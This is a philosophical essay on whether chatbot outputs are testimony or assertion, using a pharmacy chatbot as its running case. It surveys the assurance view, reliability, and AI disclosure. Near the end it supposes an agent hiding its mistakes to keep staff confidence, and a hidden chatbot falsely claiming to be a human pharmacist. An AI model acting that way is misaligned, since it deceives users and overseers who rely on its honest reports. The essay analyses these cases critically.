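The doubter cannot demand an explanation from a barometer, though, or blame it for being wrong. Buck-passing shows that people expect something from speakers that they don't expect from instruments, but it doesn't show whether that something is an extra reason for belief or only someone to complain to.

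Darwall denied that testimony gives second-personal reasons, and Hinchman, in a review of McMyler's *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, thinks McMyler has not answered Darwall. An officer's order binds her soldiers even if she is a poor tactician, because her authority comes from her office, but a speaker who is usually wrong about drugs gives nobody a reason to believe him about them, however solemnly he takes responsibility for what he says.

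Hinchman also objects to McMyler's treatment of liars. McMyler thinks a liar only pretends to take on responsibility, which seems to mean that her victim has no right to pass challenges back to her. But people who discover a lie can surely demand that the liar justify what she said. Hinchman instead holds that the responsibility comes with the act of telling, whatever the speaker privately intends. On this view, whether a chatbot can perform that act at all matters more than what goes on inside it.

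Assurance theorists also disagree about where the listener's entitlement comes from, and Nickel sorts them into two camps. Some treat an assurance as a real commitment to a listener, much like a promise. Krista Lawlor's account fits this camp. On her account, the speaker in effect says "I know" and guarantees the claim against every reasonable alternative, so that the listener can stop inquiring. A student answering an exam question gives no such guarantee, and neither does a committee chair who declares, expecting disagreement, that a stimulus package will reduce unemployment. Others derive the entitlement from norms that govern all assertion, such as the norm that people should assert only what they know or have good reason to believe.

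If assurance is like a promise, someone has to make a commitment to this patient, and perhaps nobody does when a chatbot answers her. An argument based on norms might not require that commitment. A pharmacy could require that its chatbot give only well-supported answers and discipline staff who let bad ones through. The norm would then bind the staff, and the patient would be relying on them to follow it. But Robert Brandom holds that whoever asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it, and the staff did not assert the chatbot's answer, "Yes, at that dose."

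### Whether an assurance makes a claim more likely to be true

A speaker can guarantee something and be wrong. Jennifer Lackey, Frederick Schmitt and Joseph Shieber have all argued on roughly these grounds that assurance does not supply warrant, however much it matters between people. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, grants that accepting an invitation to trust gives the listener a reason to trust. But a credible threat to hurt the listener if he trusts the speaker can outweigh that reason, just as it could outweigh his reason to go to a dinner he had agreed to attend. The threat has no bearing on whether the speaker's claim is true. Schmitt concludes that the invitation gave the listener a practical reason to trust, which is not a reason to think the claim true.

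Perhaps the speaker offers to take responsibility for having spoken carefully, which is better than an invitation. Schmitt replies that this offer comes too late. By the time the speaker makes it, she has either been careful or not, so she can only offer to accept the consequences if it turns out she wasn't. She could make the same offer about a claim she had decided by tossing a coin.

Moran compares assuring with promising, but Schmitt thinks the comparison fails when the speaker is irresponsible. A promise made irresponsibly still binds the person who made it and gives the other party a good reason to rely on it, but an assurance from someone who had no idea what he was talking about is not a good reason to believe anything.

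Moran can accept that last point because, on Schmitt's reading, he holds that assurance gives the listener a reason for belief, while background conditions determine whether that reason is a good one. These include conditions such as the speaker being sincere and having met his responsibilities in forming the belief. Moran insists that the conditions cannot give the listener a reason without the assurance. Someone you overhear saying "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain" may be practising his vowels. How much he knows about Spanish weather is irrelevant until you know what he is doing with the words.

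Shieber objects that listeners should maximise the chance that they believe something only if it is true, and that accepting assurances does not serve this goal. Nickel points out that the surest way to meet the goal would be to believe no testimony at all, so he replaces it with the weaker requirement that we form beliefs from testimony in ways that reliably produce true ones. He then gives a case that is a problem for assurance theorists even under this requirement. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, was exposed in 2011 for basing much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud believed what he told them. He was well trained and experienced, journals had vetted his papers, and he had a reputation to lose. Assurance theorists seem to have to endorse his colleagues' trust. Nickel prefers to say that where standards are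 high, as in science, listeners need independent checks and so rely much less on assurance.

Stapel's colleagues would have done no better by judging him on his apparent track record, so the case is evidence against unchecked trust in general. It also shows that accountability guarantees little, since Stapel lied despite having a great deal to lose.

Another problem for the two-tier view is that its second tier, the speaker's reliability, may supply all of the reason to believe. Hinchman raises this objection against McMyler, who adds the requirement that the speaker actually be competent and reliable. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* sets out the resulting dilemma. If assurances give reasons regardless of reliability, then an unreliable speaker and an unreliable listener could produce reasons for belief merely by trusting each other. If only a reliable speaker's assurances give reasons,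 it is unclear what trust adds to reliability.

Hinchman's own solution is to compare trust in a speaker with memory. A man who remembers having cereal for breakfast is warranted in believing that he did if his memory is reliable on such things, even if he has no evidence that it is. Similarly, a listener's trust in a speaker itself gives him warrant to believe her, provided that she is in fact trustworthy on the subject and there is no evidence against her that he ought to have. He does not have to establish either condition before believing her.

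That answers the dilemma fairly well, but it makes machines harder to exclude. Hinchman acknowledges that memory does not invite anyone to trust it, yet he still ranks it alongside telling as a source of warrant. If a person can be warranted in trusting something that tells her nothing in his sense, it is not obvious why a reliable chatbot should be different. One could reply that her memory is part of her and a company's software is not. That may matter, but it is a different objection from saying that the chatbot gives no assurance.

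### Eavesdroppers

Lackey's best-known objection uses the case of an eavesdropper. Ben, believing that he and Kate are alone in the building, tells her that their boss is sleeping with an intern. Earl is listening in. What Ben says is true and well founded, and Earl knows exactly as much about Ben's reliability as Kate does, but Ben has assured only Kate. If his assurance gives her a reason to believe him, she has a reason that Earl lacks, yet most people would say that the two have learned the same thing equally well.

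McMyler accepts the consequence. In *The epistemic significance of address* (2013), he acknowledges an overwhelming consensus that addressees and other listeners do not differ in this way, but argues that it is mistaken because only addressees may pass the buck. Ross and Hinchman add that Kate would have a special grievance if Ben proved untrustworthy, and that Ben could feel specially slighted if she doubted him. Schmitt is willing to grant all this, but denies that it affects how good their reasons are for thinking that the boss is having an affair.

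Even the difference in rights is disputed. Lawlor thinks bystanders may challenge a speaker just as addressees may. John Turri found some evidence that people do not ordinarily grant eavesdroppers that right, but Nickel suggests that privacy would explain the finding. It is intrusive to demand that someone justify a remark he did not make to you, even if you learned something from it.

Moran's view is less strict than McMyler's, and he made it clearer in his 2018 book *The Exchange of Words*. On his view, only Kate has the right to complain, but Earl can see that Ben has opened himself to her complaint, and this gives Earl the same reason to believe Ben that Kate has. That fits most people's intuition about the case. It also makes the reason look a lot like evidence, since Earl is inferring that a man who can get into trouble for being wrong is probably right.

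A patient reading a chatbot's answer is like Earl in that nobody has assured her of anything. But Earl overheard Ben assure someone else, and if the chatbot cannot assure anyone, the patient has no assurance to overhear.

### What an assurance adds to reliability

Nickel describes a case with trust and trustworthiness but no assurance. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers in the fridge are still edible. His friend Serena is trustworthy about such things, and he has good reason to think so. But instead of asking her, he uses a brain-wave detector, which correctly shows that she believes the food is edible. Nickel thinks Henrik might still not be able to conclude that it is. Serena's standards may be laxer than Henrik's, perhaps because he has just recovered from food poisoning. If he had asked her, she could have adjusted her answer to his standards. She might even properly assure him of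 something she does not believe herself, because it meets his standards but not hers. Nickel draws on Hinchman's later work, in which a speaker undertakes to help the listener know something given the listener's needs.

The detector case shows that an answer prepared for a particular listener can be worth more than an accurate reading of someone's mind, but it is less clear that responsibility makes the difference. Suppose a better detector also measured how cautious Henrik is and reported whether Serena's evidence was good enough for him. Its report would be worth as much to him as Serena's answer, even though no one had assured him of anything. A chatbot that asks about the patient's kidneys before it answers does some of what Serena does, while one that gives every patient the same answer is closer to the original detector.

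A more down-to-earth suggestion is what Nickel calls dependence-responsiveness. Speakers know that listeners rely on them and may come back with questions, so they take more care to say only what they can justify. Listeners who realize this have an additional reason to believe them. In Bayes' theorem, accountability should lower f, the chance that the speaker says yes when the answer is no. Suppose a pharmacist has an h, the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, of 0.8 and an f of 0.2. If he halves f by taking more care, a patient who starts at 0.5 should believe his "yes" to degree 0.89 instead of 0.80. The effect does not depend on any special theory of trust. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, argues that people can trust a speaker without believing that the speaker is motivated by their reliance.

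Dependence-responsiveness is a good reason to value accountable speakers, but it does not undermine the reliability view. Schmitt, who rejects the assurance view, accepts that the practice makes speakers more careful and that a willingness to take responsibility is a weak sign of truth. An accountable speaker can also take extra care over a single case. A pharmacist who finds a patient's case unusual can put the phone down and look it up because he is worried about her in particular, whereas the people who test a chatbot have to anticipate problems for patients they have not met.

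### An answer with nobody behind it

If Sparrow and colleagues are right about the testimony gap, nobody can hold a machine to account for its words. One could draw the strong conclusion that the patient then has no reason at all to believe a chatbot. Moran's remark about the rain in Spain suggests an argument for this conclusion. If a speaker's reliability becomes relevant only once we know what he is doing with his words, and a chatbot is not doing anything with its words, then its reliability never becomes relevant, and its output gives the patient no more reason to believe it than a sentence on a vocabulary card would.

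But people learn from many things that perform no speech acts, and a record of accuracy is enough to make reliability relevant. Goldberg's *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech* (2010) describes a speaker with such high standards that even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A listener who knows her record can learn from her speculations, even though she does not represent herself as having good grounds for them. Very young children are also a problem for the strong conclusion. As Schmitt argues, a listener has to recognise an assurance to accept it, and some listeners learn from testimony before they understand speakers' intentions well enough to do so.

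Assurance theorists don't need the strong conclusion either. Hinchman allows that a listener with evidence of a speaker's reliability can ignore the invitation to trust and use her as a "truth-gauge", though he objects that this is not taking her word. The patient can use a chatbot in the same way. She loses the particular kind of reason that an assurance provides, if there is such a kind, along with the speaker's extra care and someone to send her sister to.

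This moderate conclusion is much easier to defend, and it still has practical consequences. Goldberg thinks that listeners have to do more work to gain knowledge from a speech act the further it falls short of assertion, and also when they are unsure whether it is an assertion. The patient could leave some of the checking to the pharmacist, but if she relies on the chatbot, she or someone acting for her has to supply the evidence that he would have vouched for. Her sister can still ask the chatbot for its reasons, and it may give good ones, but it will not face consequences if they are bad, and whether the pharmacy would is a legal question.

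A hidden chatbot leaves the patient worse placed than a labelled one. Hinchman mentions someone who thinks he has been told that it is noon, when the speaker said "Pass me a spoon." He may have every reason to think that he heard the time, but nobody told him the time, so he only seems entitled to take the speaker's word for it. The patient who mistakes a chatbot for a pharmacist is in much the same position. She believes the answer because she thinks a professional has vouched for it, and no professional has. There may be good evidence that the chatbot is accurate, but she is not relying on it. If the chatbot had been labelled, she could have looked for that evidence and based her belief on it. The false appearance of an assurance may also wrong her.

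### The thinking behind a text

A less academic version of the argument appears in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay posted on a forum under the name TsviBT. TsviBT objects to publishing a language model's text as though a person had written it. Even when two people publish identical texts, TsviBT argues, how we should interpret each text and deal with its publisher depends on the process that produced it. Readers want the writer to stake some reputation on a claim, answer follow-up questions and correct the claim later. They also want to trace the claim to its source. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, for example, it matters a great deal whether they both got the accusation from Eve.

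Much of this is the assurance view, with the emphasis on a community that keeps track of its members rather than on a single exchange. The essay also claims, more boldly, that as of 2025 no mind of the relevant kind lay behind a model's text, so there was nobody investigating and nothing to question. Commenters criticized this claim most. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard enough task, wrote code, looked things up and corrected itself. TsviBT answered that models lack the deeper processes that generate new concepts, which is a much narrower claim than that they do not investigate. Another commenter thought the essay didn't need a theory of machine minds, since passing off a human ghostwriter's expansion of your rough draft raises nearly the same problem. In both cases you take responsibility for words you may not have read closely. TsviBT makes a similar point in the essay, that even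 if models do have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

The most useful comment compares two imaginary posts. One presents a 2,000-digit number that readers can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in number theory. The other presents first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The commenter argues that the number would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, but the accounts would be worthless if a model had made them up. The commenter adds that this is true whether or not readers can tell.

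The reply "Yes, at that dose" falls somewhere between the two. The patient cannot check it by arithmetic, but its truth does not depend on anyone's personal experience. If the reply had been "I've had several patients on both, and they did fine", it would be much closer to the veterans' accounts, and a chatbot's record on drug questions would not support it.

A pharmacist might also read the chatbot's draft, check it against the database and send it under his own name. TsviBT is impatient with people who defend their AI-written posts by saying they checked them, and argues that anyone who has really investigated a surprising claim could write something better than the model did. That may be true of an essay, but a short answer like "Yes, at that dose" leaves little to improve, and a pharmacist who has checked it can vouch for it to the patient without rewriting it.

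## What kind of act a machine's statement is

If a pharmacist checks a chatbot's draft and sends it under his own name, he has told the patient that her medicines are safe to take together. If the draft goes straight to her without this check, it is unclear whether anyone has told her anything. To assert something is to present it as true in a way that makes the speaker answerable for it, so producing the right words is not enough. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, imagine ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants have not asserted anything, and neither has a person who says the same sentence to test a microphone.

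Some philosophers think a chatbot's answer is like a reading from an instrument. Others compare it to a toddler's first attempts to tell people things, or to a character's lines in a story, and a few would call it an ordinary assertion. The disagreement matters most for the assurance view, on which the patient can get her special reason to believe only from someone capable of telling her something.

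### Instruments and station announcements

Sanford Goldberg thinks we depend on speakers in a different way from instruments. According to Freiman (2024) in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, he argues that we can assess a speaker as rational or irrational, responsible or irresponsible. If a computer gives us false information, however, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, never the computer itself. On this view, the patient relies on the chatbot in the same way she relies on her blood-pressure monitor.

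She still depends on other people when she uses the monitor. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg argues that social practices support our reliance on instruments. A woman who buys a monitor doesn't usually compare it with a hospital's. She knows the practice of making and using such devices, so she can infer that the makers probably followed its norms, and that the display is accurate and means what it seems to mean. Goldberg compares this to knowing that people who give directions are usually reliable and that people who sell used cars are not. He adds that users are entitled to expect to hear about any change to an instrument that affects its use.

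Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually say that this person's belief is true and justified but not knowledge. Goldberg replies that if people are entitled to expect someone to keep clocks running, the stopped clock violates that expectation and defeats the justification, even if the person notices nothing wrong. On this view, what a user is justified in believing depends partly on whether other people have done their jobs.

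Testing practices are well established for blood-pressure monitors but much newer for medical chatbots. The patient may hope that someone tested the pharmacy's chatbot on drug questions and tests it again after each update, but she may not yet be entitled to expect it. Until she is, she needs evidence about that particular chatbot.

In *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015), Elizabeth Fricker argues that a speaker who testifies offers her word, and that only someone who knows a thing can properly offer her word on it. Automated announcements of train times over a station loudspeaker sound like a live person making statements, but nobody is offering their word, so Fricker calls them "fake testimony". Yet in a passage that Freiman quotes, she allows that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated keeps her basis for believing it.

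Fricker is right to limit this to the case at hand. The passenger presumably believes the announcement because railways know where their trains are, which is true with or without a human announcer. A patient who thinks she is writing to a pharmacist may believe the answer because of his training, and she loses that reason when she learns that he doesn't exist.

Jennifer Lackey's reply to Fricker, *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015), makes the speaker's reliability central instead of the speaker's knowledge. But Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come only from persons, who have intentions and motives. So someone can think that reliability is what matters and still refuse to call a machine's output testimony.

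Freiman's *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023) objects that theories of instruments deal with signs, whereas chatbots produce sentences. On Alan Millar's account, for example, the fuel in a tank causes the gauge to read half full, and the driver recognises what the reading indicates. To assess her belief, we check the gauge and her eyesight. Freiman thinks that with a chatbot we must also assess the content of its sentences.

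A pocket calculator also gives its results in a language, yet we don't seem to need a special theory of calculators. Ernest Sosa describes an instrument's outputs as answers to questions. He thinks that testimony itself depends on an instrument, language, because we have no direct access to other people's minds. Chatbots differ more from other instruments in the range of questions they answer. A fuel gauge answers only one, so a driver who has seen it read correctly at full and at empty has some reason to trust it in between. A chatbot will answer questions about both drug doses and divorce law, and its accuracy on one is little evidence of its accuracy on the other.

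### Function and sanctions

According to *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

A language model that has had only its initial training on text does not meet the requirement of descriptive function, because its function is only to produce likely continuations. Developers may give the model a descriptive function by training it further to answer correctly or to stay within what its sources support. The pharmacy's chatbot could therefore meet the requirement.

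Butlin and Viebahn think that even such a model fails the requirement of sanctions. Williams and Bayne explain that, on Butlin and Viebahn's view, we can sanction a speaker only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do notice which chatbots are often wrong, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to what people think of its answers. But there is little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the model. It would need to have interests, and Butlin and Viebahn think this would probably require it to be conscious or care about something.

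They defend the demand for interests by imagining a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it responds, but it seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

The example is convincing about assertion, but it doesn't show that a listener should believe the thermometer any less. Sanctions help listeners by making false statements rarer, and the button does that too. It may well improve the thermometer's accuracy more than fear of embarrassment improves a careless pharmacist's. So a chatbot without interests might be unable to take part in the practice of assertion and still deserve as much belief as a person who can.

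### The parrot that says "red"

In their paper on the testimony gap, Sparrow and Flenady reach a harsher verdict, based on Brandom's view that people must answer for what they assert. Someone who asserts that a thing is made wholly of copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. She must also be ready to act on the claim. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child is not going to grab a favourite toy and run, so he cannot really mean what he says.

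If asserting is an act for which the agent is responsible, and machines cannot be responsible for anything, then machines cannot assert. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot be responsible because we can hold someone responsible only if we could recognise remorse in them. We recognise remorse largely through faces and voices, and they doubt that it means anything to say that something like a filing cabinet feels remorse. They accept that this is controversial, but their case would work equally well with any other argument that machines aren't responsible. They conclude that unless a human being vouches for a machine's outputs, those outputs are "evidentially worthless".

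That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another of Brandom's examples, which Sparrow and Flenady discuss at length. Someone has trained a parrot to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. Brandom denies that the parrot describes anything, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. At most, it works like a measuring instrument. But he allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is in front of the bird, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady do not dispute this.

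Suppose the parrot belongs to a blind woman, whose friends have told her over the years that it is nearly always right. A visitor arrives, the parrot squawks, and she concludes that the visitor has brought something red. She can then infer that the object is coloured and not green. The parrot doesn't need to understand any of this, since she draws the inferences herself. She has a reason for her belief, even though she can't ask the parrot to defend it or hold the parrot responsible if the object turns out to be orange.

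Sparrow and Flenady can accept most of this. They agree that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs accordingly, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. They also say that someone may vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works, if a person with a record of sound judgement has observed that it is reliable. So "evidentially worthless" applies mainly to machines that nobody has checked, which people who think only reliability counts would not advise trusting either. The remaining dispute is whether reliability gives a listener a reason only once someone has taken responsibility for it. The blind woman's case suggests the reverse, that she can responsibly rely on the parrot because it is reliable.

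The patient needs the chatbot's words, whereas the blind woman could replace the parrot with a bell that rang in the presence of red things. The patient has probably never seen this exact answer to this exact question, so she relies on a more general correlation: when the chatbot produces an English sentence about common drugs, what that sentence means in English is usually true. Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's outputs have no conceptual content. Even if they are right, the patient can read the outputs as English and check how often they are true on that reading.

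Sparrow and Flenady are more persuasive about what vouching involves. If the pharmacist repeats something a colleague told him, he can refer a challenger to the colleague. If he repeats what a chatbot produced, "the machine said so" might excuse him, but it does not justify the claim, and he has to answer the challenge himself. This may be unfair if he had no means of checking the output. Vouching can also be empty. Sparrow and Flenady point out, in the debate about autonomous weapons, that having an AI only list the targets would be no improvement if soldiers then routinely attacked everything on the list. Similarly, a pharmacist who approves every draft unread gives the patient little assurance.

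### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots cannot assert because they cannot respect the people they talk to. In Almotahari's narrow sense, a speaker respects her listener if she is disposed to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and to speak accordingly. The definition adapts Stephen Darwall's account of respect to Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which speakers cooperate by trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough for the conversation's purpose.

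According to Almotahari, if two people are engaged in a joint project and one shows the other this kind of respect, the other is free riding unless he returns it. So if chatbots respected us, we would have to respect them. But we don't have to. We owe a person an apology or an explanation if we walk away while she is in mid-sentence, but we owe a chatbot nothing if we close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that chatbots do not respect us and so cannot be cooperative speakers. This means they cannot assert, because asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when all goes well, which is by cooperating.

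Almotahari grants the objection that a sufficiently accurate chatbot would pass on knowledge whether or not it respected anyone, but compares this to the way macaques inform one another through reliable signals. Very young children are another apparent problem, since they seem to assert things without being able to cooperate in Grice's sense. Almotahari replies that they assert only in the everyday sense, not in the technical sense, in which assertion is a particular way of passing on knowledge. On this view, adults manage conversations with small children instead of cooperating with them as equals.

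This reply weakens the argument. Almotahari accepts that an adult can respect a toddler's aims in a conversation without the toddler owing anything back, because the adult is acting as a caretaker and the unequal division of labour is fair. A chatbot might similarly do most of the work for its user and be owed nothing in return. Almotahari could insist that exchanges with a toddler are not cooperative in Grice's sense, since we don't expect a small child's words to have the usual implications, but we do expect a chatbot's words to have them. A patient who reads "Yes, at that dose" will infer that a higher dose might not be safe. If training has made the chatbot add such qualifications when they matter and leave them out when they don't, she is right to read it that way.

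The argument also makes a speaker's ability to cooperate depend on whether disrespect could hurt it. Almotahari suggests that we owe people conversational respect because they can be made to feel small, and that present-day chatbots cannot. This may explain why it is fine to close the tab on a chatbot. But it seems odd that a pharmacist who became immune to slights could no longer answer a question cooperatively.

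### Between an instrument and a speaker

Freiman accepts that machines cannot testify in the ordinary sense, because they lack intentions and cannot bear responsibility, but proposes a separate category called AI-testimony. An output counts as AI-testimony if it states a proposition or allows someone to infer one, if an AI generated it with no person directly involved, and if receiving it feels like receiving testimony from a person. A defibrillator's spoken instruction to attach the pads doesn't qualify, because someone wrote it in advance. Neither does a text from your brother that your phone reads aloud, because he chose the words. But if a virtual assistant looks up how many vaccine doses people have received and composes a sentence with the number, that sentence qualifies.

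Naming such outputs is useful, but the category doesn't explain why anyone should believe them. In Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. Taken literally, this would allow a lucky guess to give the patient knowledge, so the definition needs a reliability condition. Freiman also says that a humanoid robot's face-to-face speech resembles human testimony more closely than a chat window's text does, but a lifelike face doesn't make an answer about drugs any more likely to be true.

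Williams and Bayne also look for a middle position, because they find weighty considerations on both sides. People use chatbots largely because they are informative. Chatbots also seem to switch between informing, asking, warning and storytelling. Complaints about "hallucination" assume that chatbots present some sentences as fact, since people don't object to a short story for being false. Chatbots, unlike talking clocks, can often defend or retract what they have said when users challenge them. But it is doubtful that they fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or are subject to the norms of assertion.

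Williams and Bayne suggest that assertion, like walking, develops gradually. A toddler asked what she did today may answer "zoo!" Her idea of a zoo may be vague, and she doesn't worry about her credibility, but she is doing something close to asserting that she went there. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's. For example, they describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity one way made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false. States like these play part of the role that beliefs play in people.

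Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that speech acts, such as asserting, promising and betting, are all or nothing. Williams and Bayne have the better case on understanding and belief, which plausibly come in degrees. Answerability is harder to see as a matter of degree, since a child's partial understanding of a contract does not amount to partly signing it.

The label "proto-asserter" also doesn't help a listener much. A parent learns something from "zoo!" by combining it with what she already knows about the child's day. The patient would likewise need to know which features of assertion the chatbot has and how well developed they are. The ability to defend an answer, for example, helps her only if the chatbot defends right answers better than wrong ones.

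Mallory thinks that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, but that we learn from them through make-believe. People sometimes use make-believe to learn about the real world. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we similarly pretend to ask a pocket calculator a question and read the marks on its display as the answer. The calculator doesn't know any arithmetic, but its marks reliably match the correct results.

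On this view, a chatbot is a fictional character. Sherlock Holmes can seem knowledgeable about English geography only because Arthur Conan Doyle knew some, and the chatbot's apparent competence similarly depends on the language model and its training data. What we can learn from the chatbot depends on the quality of that model and data.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a more convincing prop. They think chatbots are also closer to human speakers in substance, for the same reasons that led them to describe chatbots' statements as proto-assertions.

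The hidden chatbot is a harder case for Mallory, because a patient who believes she is writing to a pharmacist isn't pretending anything. Mallory accepts that people who take a bot for a person are mistaken, and compares them to someone who watches the film *Fargo*, believes it is based on true events, and concludes that Fargo is in North Dakota. The belief about where Fargo is is true, but Mallory expects philosophers to disagree about whether it is knowledge.

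### Machines as full asserters

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more willing to count machines as speakers. Williams and Bayne report that the two suspect existing theories of assertion are "parochial", because philosophers based them on human beings and may have mistaken accidental features of human communication for essential ones. Cappelen and Dever predict that philosophers who set those features aside will find a notion of assertion, or of saying, that fits machine-learning systems.

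Grice's own account gives some support to this suspicion. He thought that an asserter intends her listener to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because he has recognised it. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that these demands may be too strict even for ordinary adults, who often seem to get by on cruder methods. If so, it would be unfair to exclude chatbots for failing to meet them. But Williams and Bayne also point out that Cappelen and Dever have not produced the more abstract theory, or shown that it would be better than existing ones.

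Freiman and Boaz Miller argue from the example of an airport announcement. If a human employee makes an assertion when she reads it out, why doesn't a computer make one when it produces the same announcement? The message has the same function, sounds the same to passengers, and informs them in the same way. One difference is that the employee would have to explain herself if she sent everyone to the wrong gate, whereas if the computer did so, the airport would have to find someone else to explain the mistake.

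Christopher Green makes a similar argument about listeners. Beliefs from machines can have the same content and standing as beliefs from people, and listeners form them with the same abilities, so he sees no need for a separate category. Freiman rejects this view because it would credit machines with intentions, responsibility and a place in relationships of trust. But Green's point about listeners could be right even if machines have none of these, because a belief from a machine can be as well founded as one from a person who meant to inform.

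Even if chatbots count as making assertions, they still can't offer a patient everything a pharmacist can. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a machine that could assert might still be unable to apologise, because an apology requires first-person attitudes as well as first-person sentences. Some philosophers would treat the chatbot as a proxy for its owner. Löhr (2025) objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that an assertion creates commitments to a particular listener, and that treating the chatbot as a proxy cannot provide these.

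### Agents with memories and goals

Several of these arguments rely on features of chatbots from around 2023. The doubt about understanding was strongest for systems trained only on text, and Williams and Bayne already noted that many leading systems also process sound and video. Almotahari supports the argument from respect by observing that developers train models to continue text plausibly, without regard to truth. This is a fair description of initial training, but a less accurate one of later training on problems whose solutions a program can check.

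Sparrow and Flenady say that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Software that drives a car can stop at one, and an agent that reports a fault in a program can then repair it. Brandom's two-year-old fails because he doesn't act as his words require, but an agent with tools often does act as its words require. Sparrow and Flenady would still ask whether we could hold the agent responsible if it drove through the light. Almotahari would not accept memory and tools as enough either, but allows that a machine vulnerable to the relevant kind of harm could be a cooperative speaker. Mallory limits fictionalism to existing chatbots and accepts that later systems might have real intentions.

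Lasting goals could make the most difference to whether a machine meets the requirement of interests. Suppose a chain of pharmacies gives an agent the lasting goal of preventing dangerous prescriptions, and lets it keep notes on every patient. If the staff catch it making mistakes and begin to ignore its warnings, it will prevent fewer dangerous prescriptions, so its credibility helps it reach its goal. Butlin and Viebahn could call it a more elaborate thermometer, because failing to reach a goal need not be bad for the system that has it. They could also say that it cares about something in its environment, which they mention as a possible basis for interests. Without a fuller account of interests, it is hard to say which answer is right.

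It is also unclear what would lose credibility. The chain might replace the underlying model but keep the agent's name and notes, while copies of the old model stayed in use elsewhere under other names. A pharmacist who gives bad advice cannot escape his reputation as easily.

A stake in being believed might make an agent capable of assertion, but it could also make the agent less sincere, which would give listeners a new reason for caution. Faulkner's warning that speakers can lie, unlike the objects we look at, would apply to such an agent. The thermometer gains nothing from a false reading, but an agent that needs the staff's confidence might sometimes do better by concealing a mistake than by reporting it.

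### What the classification changes for the listener

If the patient has good evidence that the chatbot is accurate on questions like hers, she can learn from it whether or not it asserts anything, because calling its answer a reading or an assertion doesn't change how accurate the chatbot is. Even the philosophers who most firmly deny that machines assert allow that we can learn from reliable signals.

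The classification matters more when she has no such evidence. Burge's principle lets a listener accept claims by default only if they are presented as true. For this purpose, Butlin and Viebahn's requirement of descriptive function seems more important than their requirement of sanctions. A system whose function is to give correct answers plausibly presents them as true, even if nobody can punish it for mistakes, whereas a model that only continues text does not. A defender of the assurance view would care more about whether the speaker can answer for the claim.

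The classification also affects whether the patient can pass responsibility for defending the answer to the chatbot when her sister doubts it. If the answer was only an instrument reading, "the chatbot said so" is like "the monitor reads 140", and the patient should be ready to explain why she thinks the chatbot is reliable.

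## Whether hidden AI speech wrongs a listener when what it says is true

Suppose the pharmacy has tested its chatbot and found it exactly as accurate as its pharmacists on questions like the patient's. Its answer, "Yes, at that dose," is true, and she comes to no harm. She feels wronged when she learns a month later that software wrote it, and her complaint has to be about the concealment itself.

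### Silence, invitation and denial

The pharmacy could conceal that its chatbot is an AI by saying nothing, with a chat window that shows only the company's logo and no name or notice. It could go further and suggest to the customer that she is talking to a person, using a photograph, the name Dan, and messages like "Sorry, just finishing with another customer." Or, when she asks "Am I talking to a real person?", the chatbot could reply, "Yes, I'm one of the pharmacists."

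The denial is the easiest to judge because it is a false answer to a direct question, and the true answer about the drugs does not excuse it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build models to say they are AIs whenever a user directly asks. Most of these researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" A system can say yes to a question about its role without denying that it is an AI, so people who enjoy role-play can still do it.

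The distinction works less well at the pharmacy. "Are you a pharmacist?" looks like the question about the maths tutor, but pharmacists hold a qualification, and the patient is asking whether someone who holds it has looked at her query. An AI that answered yes would mislead her about as badly as one that claimed to be human.

A rule about direct questions also protects only the people who ask them. Marchegiani makes a related point in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, an essay that received an honourable mention in Oxford's 2024 Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics. Marchegiani says it is unreasonable to expect people to test everyone they deal with online. Dan's photograph makes it even less likely that the patient will ask.

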